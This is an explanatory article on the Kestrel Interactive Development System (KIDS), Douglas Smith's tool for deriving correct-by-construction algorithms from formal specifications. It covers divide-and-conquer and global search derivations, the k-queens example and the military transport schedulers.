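# KIDS: Douglas Smith's system for deriving algorithms from formal specifications

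## What KIDS was and how it was used

The Kestrel Interactive Development System, or KIDS, was a program for making other programs. The user wrote a formal specification, which stated in logical notation which inputs were allowed and which outputs counted as solutions. The user then chose the kind of algorithm and the optimizations from menus, and KIDS applied them to produce executable code. Douglas R. Smith, a computer scientist at the Kestrel Institute in Palo Alto, California, led the work. The institute's summary page, *KIDS (Kestrel Interactive Development System) Project*, gives 1987 to 2001 as the system's active years and lists Stephen Westfold, Limei Gilham and Thomas Pressburger alongside Smith.

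KIDS belongs to the field of program synthesis, which derives code from a formal specification in steps that each preserve the specification's meaning. The derivation also proves that the code meets the specification, so researchers call the code "correct by construction". Formal verification instead proves that code meets a specification after the code is written. Programmers usually write code first and then test it, but the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

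### From Monterey to Palo Alto

Smith began this line of work at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, soon after receiving a doctorate from Duke University in 1979. *A Design for an Automatic Programming System* (1981) sketched a system called NAPS that would design programs from the top down. It would settle the overall algorithm first, generate specifications for the parts from that, and then design the parts. *The Design of Divide and Conquer Algorithms* (1985) supplied the theory for one family of algorithms, those that split a problem into smaller ones, solve those and combine the answers. Smith proved a theorem relating what the whole algorithm does to what its parts do. With it, a designer who has fixed the splitting step, for example, can calculate what the combining step must do. The school's research program paid for part of this work with funds from the Chief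 of Naval Research.

By the time that paper appeared, Smith had moved to Kestrel, a nonprofit research center that Cordell Green founded in 1981. There he described a working system, CYPRESS, in *Top-Down Synthesis of Divide-and-Conquer Algorithms*. CYPRESS broke a specification into a hierarchy of smaller ones and assembled a program from their solutions. The user could leave out some or all of the input conditions, and CYPRESS would supply them. KIDS grew out of CYPRESS, and the two were close enough that Smith and Lowry (1990), in *Algorithm Theories and Design Tactics*, still wrote of "the KIDS/CYPRESS system".

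The software underneath KIDS grew out of a different Kestrel project, CHI, an experimental programming environment. Green led the building of CHI from 1978 to mid-1984. According to Kestrel's own account, quoted at length in HOPL's *V* (an entry in an online history of programming languages), the company Reasoning Systems turned CHI's ideas into a commercial product called REFINE, which Kestrel then adopted for its research in place of the CHI prototypes. Smith (1990) reports in *KIDS*, the main published description of the system, that Kestrel wrote KIDS almost entirely in REFINE. REFINE stored programs as syntax trees in a database, translated between trees and readable text, and compiled a very-high-level language of logic and sets into Common Lisp. It also tracked which expression on the screen was under the mouse, so a KIDS user could apply an operation by pointing.

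Most of the funding for KIDS came from the military. Smith credits the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory then sponsoring research on automated software development. He also credits an agreement with the Lockheed Corporation. In a year-end report to the Office of Naval Research in October 1990, Smith (1990) counted more than fifty programs derived with KIDS and described the system as purely an experimental testbed that Kestrel was not working to commercialize.

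### Specifications and theories

Smith writes a specification as a quadruple ⟨D, R, I, O⟩. D is the type of the inputs and R the type of the outputs. I, the input condition, picks out the members of D that the program has to handle. O, the output condition, takes an input x and a candidate output z together and is true when z is an acceptable answer for x, which Smith calls a feasible solution. The problem of sorting a list of numbers looks like this:

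- D: lists of natural numbers
- R: lists of natural numbers
- I(x): always true
- O(x, z): Bag(x) = Bag(z) and Ordered(z)

Bag(x) is the collection of elements in x, counting repeats and ignoring order, and Ordered(z) holds when the elements of z never decrease. For the input (2, 5, 1, 4), the only feasible solution is (1, 2, 4, 5). O needs both conditions because a program that always returned the empty list would satisfy the Ordered condition alone, and a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the Bag condition alone. The input condition I excludes no lists here, but in the related problem of removing the smallest element from a list, it must exclude the empty list. The program may do anything on inputs that fail I.

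The user defines the terms used in the quadruple, such as Bag and Ordered, in a separate *domain theory*, which contains the types and functions of a subject area, their definitions, and laws for reasoning about them. Most of the useful laws are distributive, meaning that they relate a property of a whole structure to properties of its pieces, as a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c does in arithmetic. For example, by one law in the KIDS library, adding an element to the end of a list without repeats leaves it free of repeats exactly when the element was not already there. The system can use this law to reason about a growing list without returning to the definition of "no repeats" at each step.

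An *algorithm theory* has the same form, a set of symbols with axioms, but it describes a way of solving problems rather than a particular problem. The theory of divide-and-conquer has a symbol for splitting an input and another for combining outputs, but doesn't specify what is split or combined. An axiom requires, roughly, that solutions to the parts combine into a solution to the whole.

Filling in the blanks requires a *theory morphism*, a translation of one theory's symbols into expressions of another that turns every axiom of the first into a theorem of the second. Suppose "split" becomes "cut the list in half" and "combine" becomes "merge two ordered lists, always taking the smaller front element". The axiom then becomes the true statement that merging the sorted halves of a list gives the sorted list, and the algorithm is mergesort. Suppose instead that "combine" becomes "put one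 list after the other". The list (5, 2, 4, 1) has sorted halves (2, 5) and (1, 4), and joining them gives (2, 5, 1, 4), which is out of order. The axiom fails, so this translation is not a morphism and does not yield a correct algorithm.

Smith and Lowry explain that one has to prove a program outline correct only once, in the abstract theory. Every morphism to a particular problem then turns the outline into a correct program for that problem. According to Kestrel Institute, the hard part of algorithm design is finding the morphism. A *design tactic* is a partly automatic procedure for finding it, and each kind of algorithm has its own tactic.

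### Directed inference and RAINBOW II

An ordinary theorem prover tries to prove a complete statement, but a designer rarely has one, because the statement worth proving contains a part the designer hasn't invented yet. Smith's *Derived Preconditions and Their Use in Program Synthesis* (1982) therefore poses a more general problem: given a goal A and a hypothesis H, find a formula P such that A follows from P and H together. If P is "true", the derivation is an ordinary proof; otherwise, P is the part the designer was missing. The same method can simplify formulas. In one of Smith's examples, about natural numbers i and j, it reduces "(i > j or i = 0) and (i < j or j = 0)" to "i = 0 or j = 0".

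KIDS had an engine called RAINBOW II for the general form of this task, which Smith named directed inference. Given assumptions, a source expression, a direction, and a list of allowed variables, the engine searched for a target expression that used only those variables and had the required relation to the source.

| Direction | What the engine derives | A use in program design |
|---|---|---|
| ⇒ | a formula that the source implies | a test for discarding hopeless sets of candidates |
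| ⇐ | a formula that implies the source | a missing condition on one part of an algorithm |
| = | a simpler equivalent expression | shorter and faster code |
| ≥ | a lower bound on the source | the smallest number a set might have to hold |
| ≤ | an upper bound on the source | the largest number a set might have to hold |

The engine rewrote expressions using rules, each of which allowed one expression to be replaced by another, in a stated direction, when some condition held. Smith put the library at over 500 rules, while his book chapter *KIDS* (Smith 1991) put it at over 700. RAINBOW II retrieved rules by the main symbol of the expression and the direction wanted. It chose among its answers by weighing an estimate of the computation required against the number of one-way steps in each derivation, because implications and inequalities, unlike equations, can lose information.

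The number of possible derivations grows exponentially with their length. If ten rules apply at every step, there are a hundred derivations of two steps and ten billion of ten. Smith therefore kept the deductions short. The design tactics gave the engine narrow problems that it could usually solve without deep search, and the engine stopped at a fixed resource limit and returned the best answer found so far. For some tasks, stopping early does not affect correctness. When the engine is deriving a test for discarding candidates, for example, "true" is always an acceptable answer because every formula implies it. That test discards nothing, but further search tends to find stronger ones. Still, Smith listed the reliance on general-purpose deduction among the system's problems, along with gaps in the rule library, and noted that T. C. Wang, a colleague at Kestrel, was building a faster engine.

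### The user's six steps

A typical session ran from domain theory to compiled code in six steps, though the user could apply any of the operations in any order.

The user did most of the first step, building the *domain theory*, by choosing the concepts and writing down definitions and laws. KIDS could check common properties such as associativity and derive some distributive laws from the definitions. Smith says this step is often the hardest, as it was when he worked on Costas arrays. These are orderings of the numbers 1 to n, useful for radar and sonar signals, in which no row of a certain table of differences contains a repeat. Smith first built the theory around single rows of the table, but the laws were so complicated that he struggled to work them out. A second theory, which took the whole table as its basic object, had simple distributive laws, and the rest of the design went smoothly.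 The job took about a week. From such cases, Smith concluded that users should prefer concepts with simple distributive laws, since over 80 percent of the laws that KIDS needed were distributive.

However, a good formulation cannot make up for missing knowledge. When someone outside Kestrel challenged the group to enumerate certain projective planes, a kind of finite geometry, KIDS produced an algorithm that Smith judged better than most programmers could have designed from the same simple understanding of the problem. The group later learned that mathematicians had written about the subject in depth, and that using their work would have led to a much better algorithm.

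Next the user wrote the *specification* in the vocabulary of the domain theory, usually for a function that returned the set of all feasible solutions. KIDS parsed the specification and stored it in a form that later operations could work on.

In the third step, the person picked a *design tactic* from a menu and pointed at the specification. In 1990 the choices were reduction to an existing library routine, divide-and-conquer, local search (which improves one candidate by small changes) and global search (which repeatedly splits a set of candidates and discards subsets that cannot contain a solution). This was the only operation that still needed the person's help while it ran. With global search, the person chose a theory from the library, and KIDS matched it to the problem and derived possible tests for discarding candidates. The person then selected some of the tests. Any selection gave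 a correct program, but a poor selection could make it very slow.

The output of a tactic was correct and usually inefficient, hence the fourth step, *optimization*. The person pointed at an expression and named a method, and KIDS did the rest, within seconds for every method except simplification, which can be arbitrarily hard. The main methods were these:

- *Simplification* replaces an expression by a simpler one that has the same value, if necessary using facts known to hold at that place in the program.
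- *Partial evaluation* replaces a call to a general function by the function's definition and then simplifies it for the particular arguments in the call.
- *Finite differencing* replaces a repeated computation by a stored value that the program updates when its inputs change, as when it adds one to a stored length and avoids recounting a list.

Users had to judge where each method would be useful, and Smith observed that they needed practice to develop this judgment.

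*Data type refinement*, the fifth step, replaces an abstract type such as a set with a concrete representation such as a linked list or a row of bits. The user chose the representation, and a separate system called DTRE, by Lee Blaine of Kestrel, worked out the details. Kestrel had not finished integrating DTRE with KIDS in 1990. Smith acknowledges that the refinements in his paper's main example required some manual transformation, and that the text is written as if the two systems were smoothly integrated. For the last step, *compilation*, the user only had to give the command, and KIDS compiled the program into Common Lisp and then into machine code.

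### What "correct by construction" guarantees

The guarantee concerns the relation between the program and its specification. In the notation above, a program F that KIDS derives should satisfy

for every x in D: if I(x), then F(x) = {z | O(x, z)}.

For every legal input, the program returns all the feasible solutions and nothing else. Each transformation preserves this property, so the final program has it if the initial one did. Smith and Green (1996), in *Toward Practical Applications of Software Synthesis*, describe the code as "guaranteed to be consistent with the given problem specification", though this guarantee does not cover speed.

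KIDS could not detect that a specification omitted something the user wanted, because it had no other record of what that was. For example, a user who specified sorting but forgot the Bag condition, which requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, could receive a program that satisfied the specification but lost the data.

The correctness of a derived program also depended on the laws in the domain theory. KIDS derived some of these laws from definitions, but users entered others directly, and the engine applied them as true. Such laws are easy to get wrong. In explaining distributive laws, Smith gives a + (b × c) = (a + b) × (a + c) as a familiar law of arithmetic. This holds in Boolean logic, with "or" for + and "and" for ×, but not for numbers. If a, b and c are all 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. The error is in the explanatory text, and there is no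 sign that it reached the rule library. If a user had entered it as a rule about integers, KIDS could have applied every rule correctly and still produced a wrong program.

The guarantee also covers only the steps done by machine. It excludes the hand adjustments for DTRE and the fastest version of the Costas array program, which Smith's group translated into C by hand. Even for the machine's steps, it depends on KIDS and the compilers below it being free of relevant errors.

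When a specification turned out to be wrong, the user changed it and derived the program again. KIDS could replay earlier design decisions after such a change, but only in a rudimentary way, and Smith named support for this kind of revision as one of the system's two weakest areas. The other was coverage, the range of ordinary software for which KIDS had enough programming knowledge to be useful.

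## Deriving algorithms by divide-and-conquer and global search

Divide-and-conquer and global search both break a problem into smaller ones. A divide-and-conquer program must solve all of them. For example, to sort a list by halves, it must sort both halves. A global search program instead divides up the possible answers, so an answer found in any part solves the whole problem. Smith and Lowry therefore classify divide-and-conquer as "and-reduction" and global search as "or-reduction".

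### Divide-and-conquer

The program scheme, an outline with blanks for the operations, looks like this:

```
F(x) = if Primitive(x)
       then Directly_Solve(x)
       else let (x1, x2) = Decompose(x)
            in Compose(G(x1), F(x2))
```

If the input is simple enough, the program F solves it directly. Otherwise F decomposes the input into two parts, applies G to one and itself to the other, and composes the results. G is usually F itself, as in mergesort, or the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

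The operations have to suit one another. Smith's 1985 paper on divide-and-conquer states the condition they must meet, the Strong Problem Reduction Principle:

O_Decompose(x0, x1, x2) ∧ O_G(x1, z1) ∧ O_F(x2, z2) ∧ O_Compose(z0, z1, z2) ⇒ O_F(x0, z0)

Each O is the output condition of the operation whose name follows it. The formula means that if x0 decomposes into x1 and x2, z1 and z2 are correct answers for those parts, and z1 and z2 compose to z0, then z0 is a correct answer for x0.

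Smith proved that F meets its specification if this principle holds, each operation meets its own specification, and x2 is always smaller than x0 in some ordering that cannot descend forever. The proof is by induction. Suppose F is correct on all inputs smaller than x0. Then F is correct on x2, G is correct on x1, and the principle implies that F is correct on x0. The proof depends only on what the operations compute, not how they compute it, so a designer can specify Compose first and write it later.

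The theorem also gives a method of design. The specification supplies O_F. If the designer picks a simple Decompose, the only unknown left in the principle is O_Compose, and the designer can solve for it. Smith (1993), in *Derivation of Parallel Sorting Algorithms*, does this for mergesort. Let Decompose be any split of the input into two smaller parts that together hold the same elements, and let G be the sorting program itself. Writing + for the pooling of two bags, the derivation runs as follows:

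1. The goal is Bag(x0) = Bag(z0) and Ordered(z0).
2. The parts hold the same elements as the input, so the goal becomes Bag(x1) + Bag(x2) = Bag(z0) and Ordered(z0).
3. The answers z1 and z2 are correct for their parts, so Bag(x1) = Bag(z1) and Bag(x2) = Bag(z2). The goal becomes Bag(z1) + Bag(z2) = Bag(z0) and Ordered(z0).

The last line contains only the inputs and output of Compose, so it can serve as Compose's output condition. Reasoning forwards from the same assumptions shows that z1 and z2 are ordered, which gives the input condition. Compose must therefore take two ordered lists and return one ordered list of all their elements, which is the specification of a merge. The derivation does not require the two parts to be equal in size. Smith left the sizes open until the end and then chose halves because they gave the shortest running time.

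If the designer instead fixes Compose as "prepend an element", which puts a number a in front of a sorted list z2, then Decompose is the unknown. It must return a number a and a remaining list x2, and G is the identity because a single number needs no sorting. The result has the right elements only if x0 consists of a and the elements of x2. It is ordered only if a is no greater than any element of z2, which has the same elements as x2. Decompose must therefore select the smallest element and return it with the rest of the list, so the algorithm is selection sort. An empty list has no smallest element, so Primitive tests for an empty list.

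Smith designed the selection step by applying the method again, this time with Decompose fixed as "separate the first element from the rest". The derived Compose compares the first element with the smallest of the rest, keeps the smaller and puts the other back. For the list (2, 5, 1, 4), the rest yields 1 with (5, 4) left over. Since 1 is smaller than 2, the result is 1 with (2, 5, 4) left over. If the designer fixes Compose as joining two lists end to end, rather than prepending one element, the method leads to quicksort.

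In the same paper, Smith considers the problem of finding the smallest polygon that encloses a set of points in the plane. He divides the points with a vertical line and derives that Compose, given the polygons for the left and right sides, must find one that encloses both and uses only their corners. He does not derive code for Compose, although joining the two polygons efficiently is a large part of the programmer's work.

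KIDS could do only part of this. It derived a variant of sequential mergesort, but simplifying assumptions in its divide-and-conquer tactic ruled out the 1993 paper's main example, Batcher's odd-even sort. This is a mergesort for parallel machines whose merge step is also a divide-and-conquer algorithm. To merge (1, 4) and (2, 3), it merges the elements in odd positions to get (1, 2) and those in even positions to get (3, 4). Interleaving these lists would put the 3 before the 2, so it swaps those two elements, then interleaves (1, 3) with (2, 4) to get (1, 2, 3, 4). With n processors, sorting n elements takes time proportional to (log n)².

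Smith derived the algorithm on paper, after working out nine theorems about sorted and interleaved lists. According to Smith, most of that theory would have had to be developed by hand even with KIDS. The paper also discusses bitonic sort, a related algorithm that depends on a special property of sequences, but does not settle whether a designer could find such a property systematically or would have to invent it. Still, Smith and Lowry report dozens of algorithms derived with the divide-and-conquer tactics, including a new one that was asymptotically faster than its predecessors.

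### Global search

A global search program starts with a set that contains every solution. It repeatedly splits sets, discards some, and extracts candidate solutions where it can. Binary search, backtracking and branch-and-bound all work this way. The sets may be huge or infinite, so the program represents each one by a compact *space descriptor*. In the k-queens problem, which asks for all ways to place k queens on a k×k chessboard so that none attacks another, the descriptor [1, 3] represents every placement with queens in row 1 of the first column and row 3 of the second.

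Global search theory adds four main operations to the problem specification. In the table, x is the problem input, z is a candidate, and r and s are descriptors.

| Operation | Meaning | In k-queens |
|---|---|---|
| r₀(x) | the initial space | [ ], the empty placement |
| Satisfies(z, r) | z belongs to the set that r describes | z begins with r |
| Split(x, r, s) | s is one of the subsets of r | s is r with one more queen |
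| Extract(z, r) | the program can read z directly off r | z equals r |

Smith gives five axioms, GS0 to GS4. With Legal(x, r) for "r is a legal descriptor for input x", the three central ones are:

- **GS1:** I(x) ∧ Legal(x, r) ∧ Split(x, r, s) ⇒ Legal(x, s) ∧ r ≻ s. Splitting a legal descriptor gives legal descriptors that are smaller in the ordering ≻.
- **GS2:** I(x) ∧ O(x, z) ⇒ Satisfies(z, r₀(x)). The initial space contains every feasible solution.
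- **GS3:** I(x) ∧ Legal(x, r) ⇒ (Satisfies(z, r) = ∃s (Split\*(x, r, s) ∧ Extract(z, s))). A candidate belongs to a set exactly when the program can extract it after finitely many splits. Split\* means zero or more splits.

GS2 and GS3 together ensure that the search can reach every solution. GS0 makes the initial descriptor legal, and GS4 rules out infinite descending chains in ≻, so no branch of the search goes on forever. Smith and Lowry's version of the theory omits the ordering, so it does not guarantee that every branch ends.

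Any set of operations that satisfies the axioms can fill the blanks in the following program:

```
F(x) = if Φ(x, r₀(x)) then F_gs(x, r₀(x)) else { }

F_gs(x, r) = {z | Extract(z, r) ∧ O(x, z)}
             ∪ the union of F_gs(x, s) over all s
               such that Split(x, r, s) ∧ Φ(x, s)
```

F_gs collects the solutions it can extract from the current set and adds those it finds in the subsets. Φ is the *necessary filter*, the test for discarding subsets. It must satisfy

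∃z (Satisfies(z, r) ∧ O(x, z)) ⇒ Φ(x, r).

Φ is true of any r that contains a solution, so the program loses no solutions by discarding r when Φ is false. Φ may also be true of a set without solutions. The program then wastes time searching that set, but it cannot return a wrong answer, because it checks every extracted candidate against O.

The ideal filter would keep only the sets that contain a solution, but computing it usually takes too long. Smith and Lowry note that even among weaker filters, a designer has to weigh how much a test discards against how long it takes to run. They also describe sufficient filters, which keep only sets certain to contain a solution. These can discard other solutions, so they mainly suit problems where one solution is enough. Heuristic filters carry no guarantee, though a fast one may perform best in practice. *Theory and Techniques for Synthesizing a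 Family of Graph Algorithms* (2012) later built a theory of breadth-first search on dominance relations, which let a program drop one partial solution when another is at least as good.

### The k-queens derivation

Smith's 1990 paper follows the k-queens problem from specification to compiled code. It represents a placement as a list, *assign*, in which assign(i) is the row of the queen in column i. For any k of at least 1, the program must return every list that meets three conditions:

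- the list contains each row from 1 to k exactly once;
- no two queens have the same value of assign(i) − i, which identifies the diagonals that run upwards from left to right;
- no two queens have the same value of assign(i) + i, which identifies the diagonals that run downwards.

The paper's sample solution for four queens, [3, 1, 2, 4], breaks the second condition because the queens in columns 2 and 3 both have a difference of −1. The actual solutions are [2, 4, 1, 3] and [3, 1, 4, 2].

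The specification already includes some of the design, because a list that gives one row for each column cannot put two queens in the same column. Smith expected that KIDS could derive a similar algorithm from a more abstract specification that maps each queen to a square, but he had not tried it.

The user picks a library theory that enumerates all lists of at most m elements drawn from a finite set S. KIDS must then find values of S and m for which these lists include every queens solution. A solution lists each of the rows 1 to k once, so S can be {1..k} and m can be k. Smith proved that substituting such values into a library theory always gives a valid global search theory for the new problem. Without a filter, the resulting program would build every list of up to k rows, which for a 4×4 board is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 lists.

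To derive the filter, the inference engine assumes that a partial placement p followed by some list r is a solution, and looks for conditions on p that follow from this assumption. By a distributive law, "p followed by r repeats no row" is equivalent to three statements together: p repeats no row, r repeats no row, and p and r have no row in common. A filter may refer only to k and p, so the engine drops the two statements that involve r. The remaining statement still follows from the original condition, as a necessary filter must. The same reasoning works for the diagonals. The engine offers a menu of derived conditions, and the user selects three: p has no two queens in the same row, no two on the same upward diagonal, and no two on the same downward diagonal. This filter cuts the 341 lists on the 4×4 board to 17.

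The filter accepts the placement [1, 3] because its queens, in column 1, row 1 and column 2, row 3, do not attack each other. Rows 2 and 4 remain for column 3. A queen in row 2 would have the same sum of row and column as the queen in column 2 (2 + 3 = 3 + 2 = 5), and a queen in row 4 would have the same difference (4 − 3 = 3 − 2 = 1). Both choices fail, so the program abandons the branch. An ideal filter would have avoided this extra round of tests by discarding [1, 3], since the set it describes contains no solution. Constraint propagation, which works out what a partial solution already forces, could have caught the problem at [1, 3].

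The first program is correct, but each time it adds a queen, it retests the whole placement, including pairs of queens that have already passed. KIDS records the filter as a condition that holds whenever F_gs runs, and its simplifier uses that fact to remove the repeated tests, so that only the new queen is tested against the earlier ones. Partial evaluation then specializes the test for a single new queen. If p has n queens and the new one goes in row i, the test for upward diagonals becomes p(a) − a ≠ i − (n + 1) for every earlier column a.

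**Finite differencing.** The program still scans all the earlier queens for each test. Finite differencing removes the scan in two stages. KIDS first gives F_gs an extra parameter that always equals a chosen expression, and then uses the laws in its library to calculate the parameter's new value from the old one. The user begins with the expression "the rows 1 to k that do not occur in p". When the program adds a queen in row i, the new set is the old set without i. The user next selects the set of differences, the set of sums and the length of p. For [1, 3], the stored values are:

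- free rows: {2, 4};
- occupied upward diagonals: {0, 1};
- occupied downward diagonals: {2, 5};
- number of queens placed: 2.

The program can now reject row 2 by finding 5 in the set of downward diagonals and row 4 by finding 1 in the set of upward diagonals. Smith points out that many programmers would think of keeping a set of free rows, whereas KIDS introduced it through a transformation that contains nothing specific to chess. His claim is fair for the bookkeeping, but the user still chose which expressions to store, and the user's domain theory supplied the idea of identifying diagonals by sums and differences.

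A last simplification separates the case in which no free rows remain, when the placement is complete. With shorter names than Smith's, the program is now:

```
Queens(k) = Q([ ], {1..k}, { }, { }, 0)

Q(p, free, up, down, n) =
  if free is empty then {p}
  else the union, over each i in free
       with i − (n+1) not in up and i + (n+1) not in down,
       of Q(append(p, i), free − {i},
            up ∪ {i − (n+1)}, down ∪ {i + (n+1)}, n+1)
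```

The user chooses to implement the three sets as bit vectors, in which each bit records whether a particular number is present. Bit vectors need known limits, so the inference engine derives bounds on the contents of each set. The upward diagonals, for example, range from 1 − k to k − 1. The placement becomes a linked list stored in reverse, so that adding a queen takes constant time and different placements can share their common beginning. The user also has to set a maximum value for k, so the final program covers fewer inputs than the original specification. The manual adjustments for DTRE occurred during this step.

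On a SUN-4/110 workstation, the unoptimized program took just under 60 minutes to find all 92 solutions for eight queens, and the optimized program took less than one second. Smith puts the work at each node of the search at O(k²) before optimization and O(1) after it, excluding the cost of combining solutions. Both programs use the same filter and visit the same placements, so the speedup comes entirely from doing less work at each placement. The program became more than a thousand times faster, but k² is only 64 for eight queens, so the default data representations and other constant costs probably account for much of the difference.

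The baseline for this comparison is KIDS's own unoptimized output, so the figures measure only how much the optimizations improved a slow program. Smith judged KIDS code to be comparable to a competent programmer's, but he gives no timing of a hand-written queens program to compare with.

The user made 16 high-level decisions during the derivation, some with smaller decisions inside them, and KIDS applied hundreds of low-level rules to carry them out. The derivation took about 15 minutes on the same machine, excluding the time spent building the domain theory. Smith does not say whether that figure includes the manual work on data types. He thought the number of decisions could easily be reduced, since many were calls to the simplifier that the system could have made automatically. He also thought the entire derivation might one day run without a user. Flener, Zidoum and Hnich later adapted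 the approach to graph colouring, n-queens and similar problems in *Schema-Guided Synthesis of Constraint Logic Programs*. Their target was a constraint language that does the pruning itself, and they judged that synthesis could become fully automatic with little effort.

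## Deriving military transport schedulers

After deriving small programs such as k-queens, Kestrel applied global search to planning military transport. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency sponsored the project from March 1991 to September 1994. The project produced a family of programs called the Kestrel Transportation Scheduler (KTS). *Synthesis of High-Performance Transportation Schedulers* (Smith, Parra and Westfold, 1995) describes the derivation and includes the domain theory and derived code.

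### The task

US military planners list everything that an operation has to move in a database called a TPFDD (Time-Phased Force and Deployment Data). Each record holds one or more movement requirements, each specifying the type and quantity of the load, its departure and arrival ports, when it becomes available and when it must arrive. Smith and Parra's *Transformational Approach to Transportation Scheduling* gives the example of two tons of cargo that must get from an air base in Georgia to an airport in Italy within a day. It also describes a plan for evacuating noncombatants from a Pacific island nation, with more than 737,000 passengers and 1.4 million tons of cargo to move by air.

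The scheduler receives a list of movements and a list of aircraft and ships, and assigns every movement to a trip. The formal specification has eleven constraints:

- everything on a trip has the same departure port and the same arrival port (two constraints);
- a trip starts no earlier than the release time of any load on it, arrives no earlier than any load's earliest arrival date, and arrives no later than any load's due date (three);
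- a vehicle has time to return between one trip and the next (one);
- the loads fit the vehicle's passenger capacity and its cargo capacity (two);
- the vehicle can carry that type of load (one);
- the schedule uses only the available vehicles and includes every movement (two).

The problem is NP-complete, so a search for a schedule can take exponentially long in the worst case. This version leaves out crews, maintenance and port limits, which Kestrel added in more elaborate specifications.

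### From reservations to trips

Smith and colleagues first describe a schedule as a set of reservations, each made up of a movement, a vehicle and a start time. They then change the description in four steps:

```
{ ⟨movement, vehicle, start⟩ }          a set of reservations
movement → ⟨vehicle, start⟩             each movement has one reservation
⟨vehicle, start⟩ → {movements}          group movements that travel together
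vehicle → (start → {movements})         separate the vehicle from the time
vehicle → [ ⟨start, {movements}⟩ ... ]  list each vehicle's trips in order
```

The third line introduces trips, and a trip's manifest is the set of movements on it. The last line turns a schedule into an itinerary for each vehicle.

The change matters most for the constraint on return journeys. With reservations, the program has to compare every pair of movements on the same vehicle to check that they start together or that one trip is over before the other starts. For n movements there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 movements. With itineraries, the program only has to compare each trip with the next one, because if trip 1 is over before trip 2 starts, and trip 2 before trip 3, then trip 1 is also over before trip 3. A hundred movements make at most 100 trips, so 99 comparisons are enough. Each comparison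 is also simpler, because the itinerary already fixes the order of the trips.

Smith and colleagues estimate that a straightforward formulation of a plan with over 15,000 movements would need 120,125,000 constraints, and that using the structure of the problem reduces this to about 108,700. The first number is exactly half the square of 15,500, so it appears to count every pair of movements. The researchers thought even the smaller set was too large to store and process explicitly, so KTS has the constraints built into its code.

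Smith and colleagues made this improvement to the specification themselves, before KIDS ran the first design tactic. The derivation they list starts from a specification that already returns a sequence of trips for each vehicle.

### Deriving constraint propagation

In the global search theory for scheduling, a space descriptor is a partial schedule. Each trip in it has a window from the earliest to the latest time it could start. The search begins with empty itineraries. To split a partial schedule, the program takes the next unscheduled movement and tries it on each existing trip and on a new trip at the end of each itinerary. KIDS derives necessary filters as it did for k-queens. One simplifies to a check that the new load and the trip have the same departure port.

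A filter can only keep or discard a whole set of candidates. Constraint propagation can also shrink the set, which often exposes a contradiction sooner. To derive it, KIDS looks for *cutting constraints*, conditions Ψ that every feasible solution in the set must meet:

Satisfies(z, r) ∧ O(x, z) ⇒ Ψ(x, z, r)

For example, a trip that carries a load released at hour 4 must start at hour 4 or later. This condition applies to a single schedule, but the program works with windows that represent many schedules. KIDS therefore needs a condition under which every start time in the window is acceptable. Westfold and Smith (2001), in *Synthesis of Efficient Constraint Satisfaction Programs*, derive it from the general law that every number from a upwards is at least b exactly when a is at least b. The resulting condition is that the earliest start time in the window is at least 4.

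If a descriptor r violates such a condition, the program should shrink it just enough to satisfy the condition. Smith and colleagues use a version of Tarski's fixed-point theorem, which calls for a function f with three properties:

- f is monotone, so applying it to a larger set never gives a smaller result;
- f never enlarges a set;
- f leaves a set unchanged exactly when the set satisfies the cutting constraints.

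Applying f repeatedly until nothing changes then gives the largest descriptor within r that satisfies the constraints, so the program removes no more than the constraints require.

Finding a suitable f is difficult in general, but KIDS can find one for constraints of the form B(x, r) ⊒ r. Here B is a monotone function that computes a bound from the current descriptor, and ⊒ means "contains". Then f(x, r) = B(x, r) ⊓ r, which keeps what the bound and the current descriptor have in common.

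For transport, this produces two update rules. Let est(i) and lst(i) be the earliest and latest start times of a vehicle's i-th trip, travel(i) its one-way travel time, and round(i) the time it needs before the next trip can start. In Smith and Parra's version, the rules are:

```
est(i) becomes the largest of
    est(i)
    est(i−1) + round(i−1)
    the latest release time on trip i
    the latest of the earliest-arrival dates on trip i, minus travel(i)

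lst(i) becomes the smallest of
    lst(i)
    lst(i+1) − round(i)
    the earliest due date on trip i, minus travel(i)
```

Suppose an aircraft needs 10 hours for a round trip and has two trips planned, with start windows of [0, 20] and [5, 12]. The first trip cannot start before hour 0, so the second cannot start before hour 10, and its window becomes [10, 12]. The second trip must start by hour 12, so the first must start by hour 2, and its window becomes [0, 2]. Another round of updates changes nothing, so the program has reached the fixed point.

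Now the program tries to add cargo released at hour 4 to the first trip. The earliest start becomes 4 and the latest is still 2, so no start time remains. This partial schedule therefore cannot work, and the program tries the cargo elsewhere. Without propagation, the first window would have become [4, 20], which still contains possible start times, and the program might have placed many more loads before it found the conflict.

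**Updating only what changes.** Adding a load to one trip usually affects few windows, so it would be wasteful to recompute them all. When KIDS generates the program, it works out which values depend on which others. A change to est(i) can affect only the next trip's earliest start, and a change to lst(i) can affect only the previous trip's latest start. KIDS then writes a procedure for each kind of change. In outline, the one for earliest start times is:

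```
Raise(i, t) =
  if t ≤ est(i)       then stop, since the window is already tight enough
  else if t > lst(i)  then fail, since no start time remains
  else set est(i) to t
       and, if there is a trip i+1, call Raise(i+1, t + round(i))
```

Many other constraint solvers store the dependencies as a network of links and follow them at run time, which uses memory and requires upkeep. As with k-queens, the program tests only what is new, so when a load joins trip i, the program compares that load's release time with est(i).

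After placing every movement, the program must choose a start time from each trip's window. Taking the earliest time for every trip always works, and in the example it gives hours 0 and 10. Mixing early and late times may not work. Starting the first trip at hour 2 and the second at hour 10 would leave the aircraft only eight hours for a ten-hour round trip.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The search can miss feasible schedules because the program adds new trips only at the end of an itinerary. Westfold and Smith acknowledge in a footnote that a complete search would have to allow insertions anywhere. The program takes movements in order of due date, and they report that the restriction has caused no trouble in practice.

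The program could miss a schedule that works. For example, suppose one aircraft with a 10-hour round trip has to carry two loads that cannot share a trip. Load A must leave between hours 20 and 25, and load B between hours 0 and 28. Flying B at hour 0 and A at hour 20 would work. But if the travel times are equal, A has the earlier due date, so the program places A first. B must then wait until hour 30, which is too late, and the program finds no schedule.

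The theory printed in 1995 has the same restriction, so it violates the global search axiom that the program can extract every candidate in a set after finitely many splits. A schedule the program returns can still be correct, but if the program fails to find one, that does not prove that none exists.

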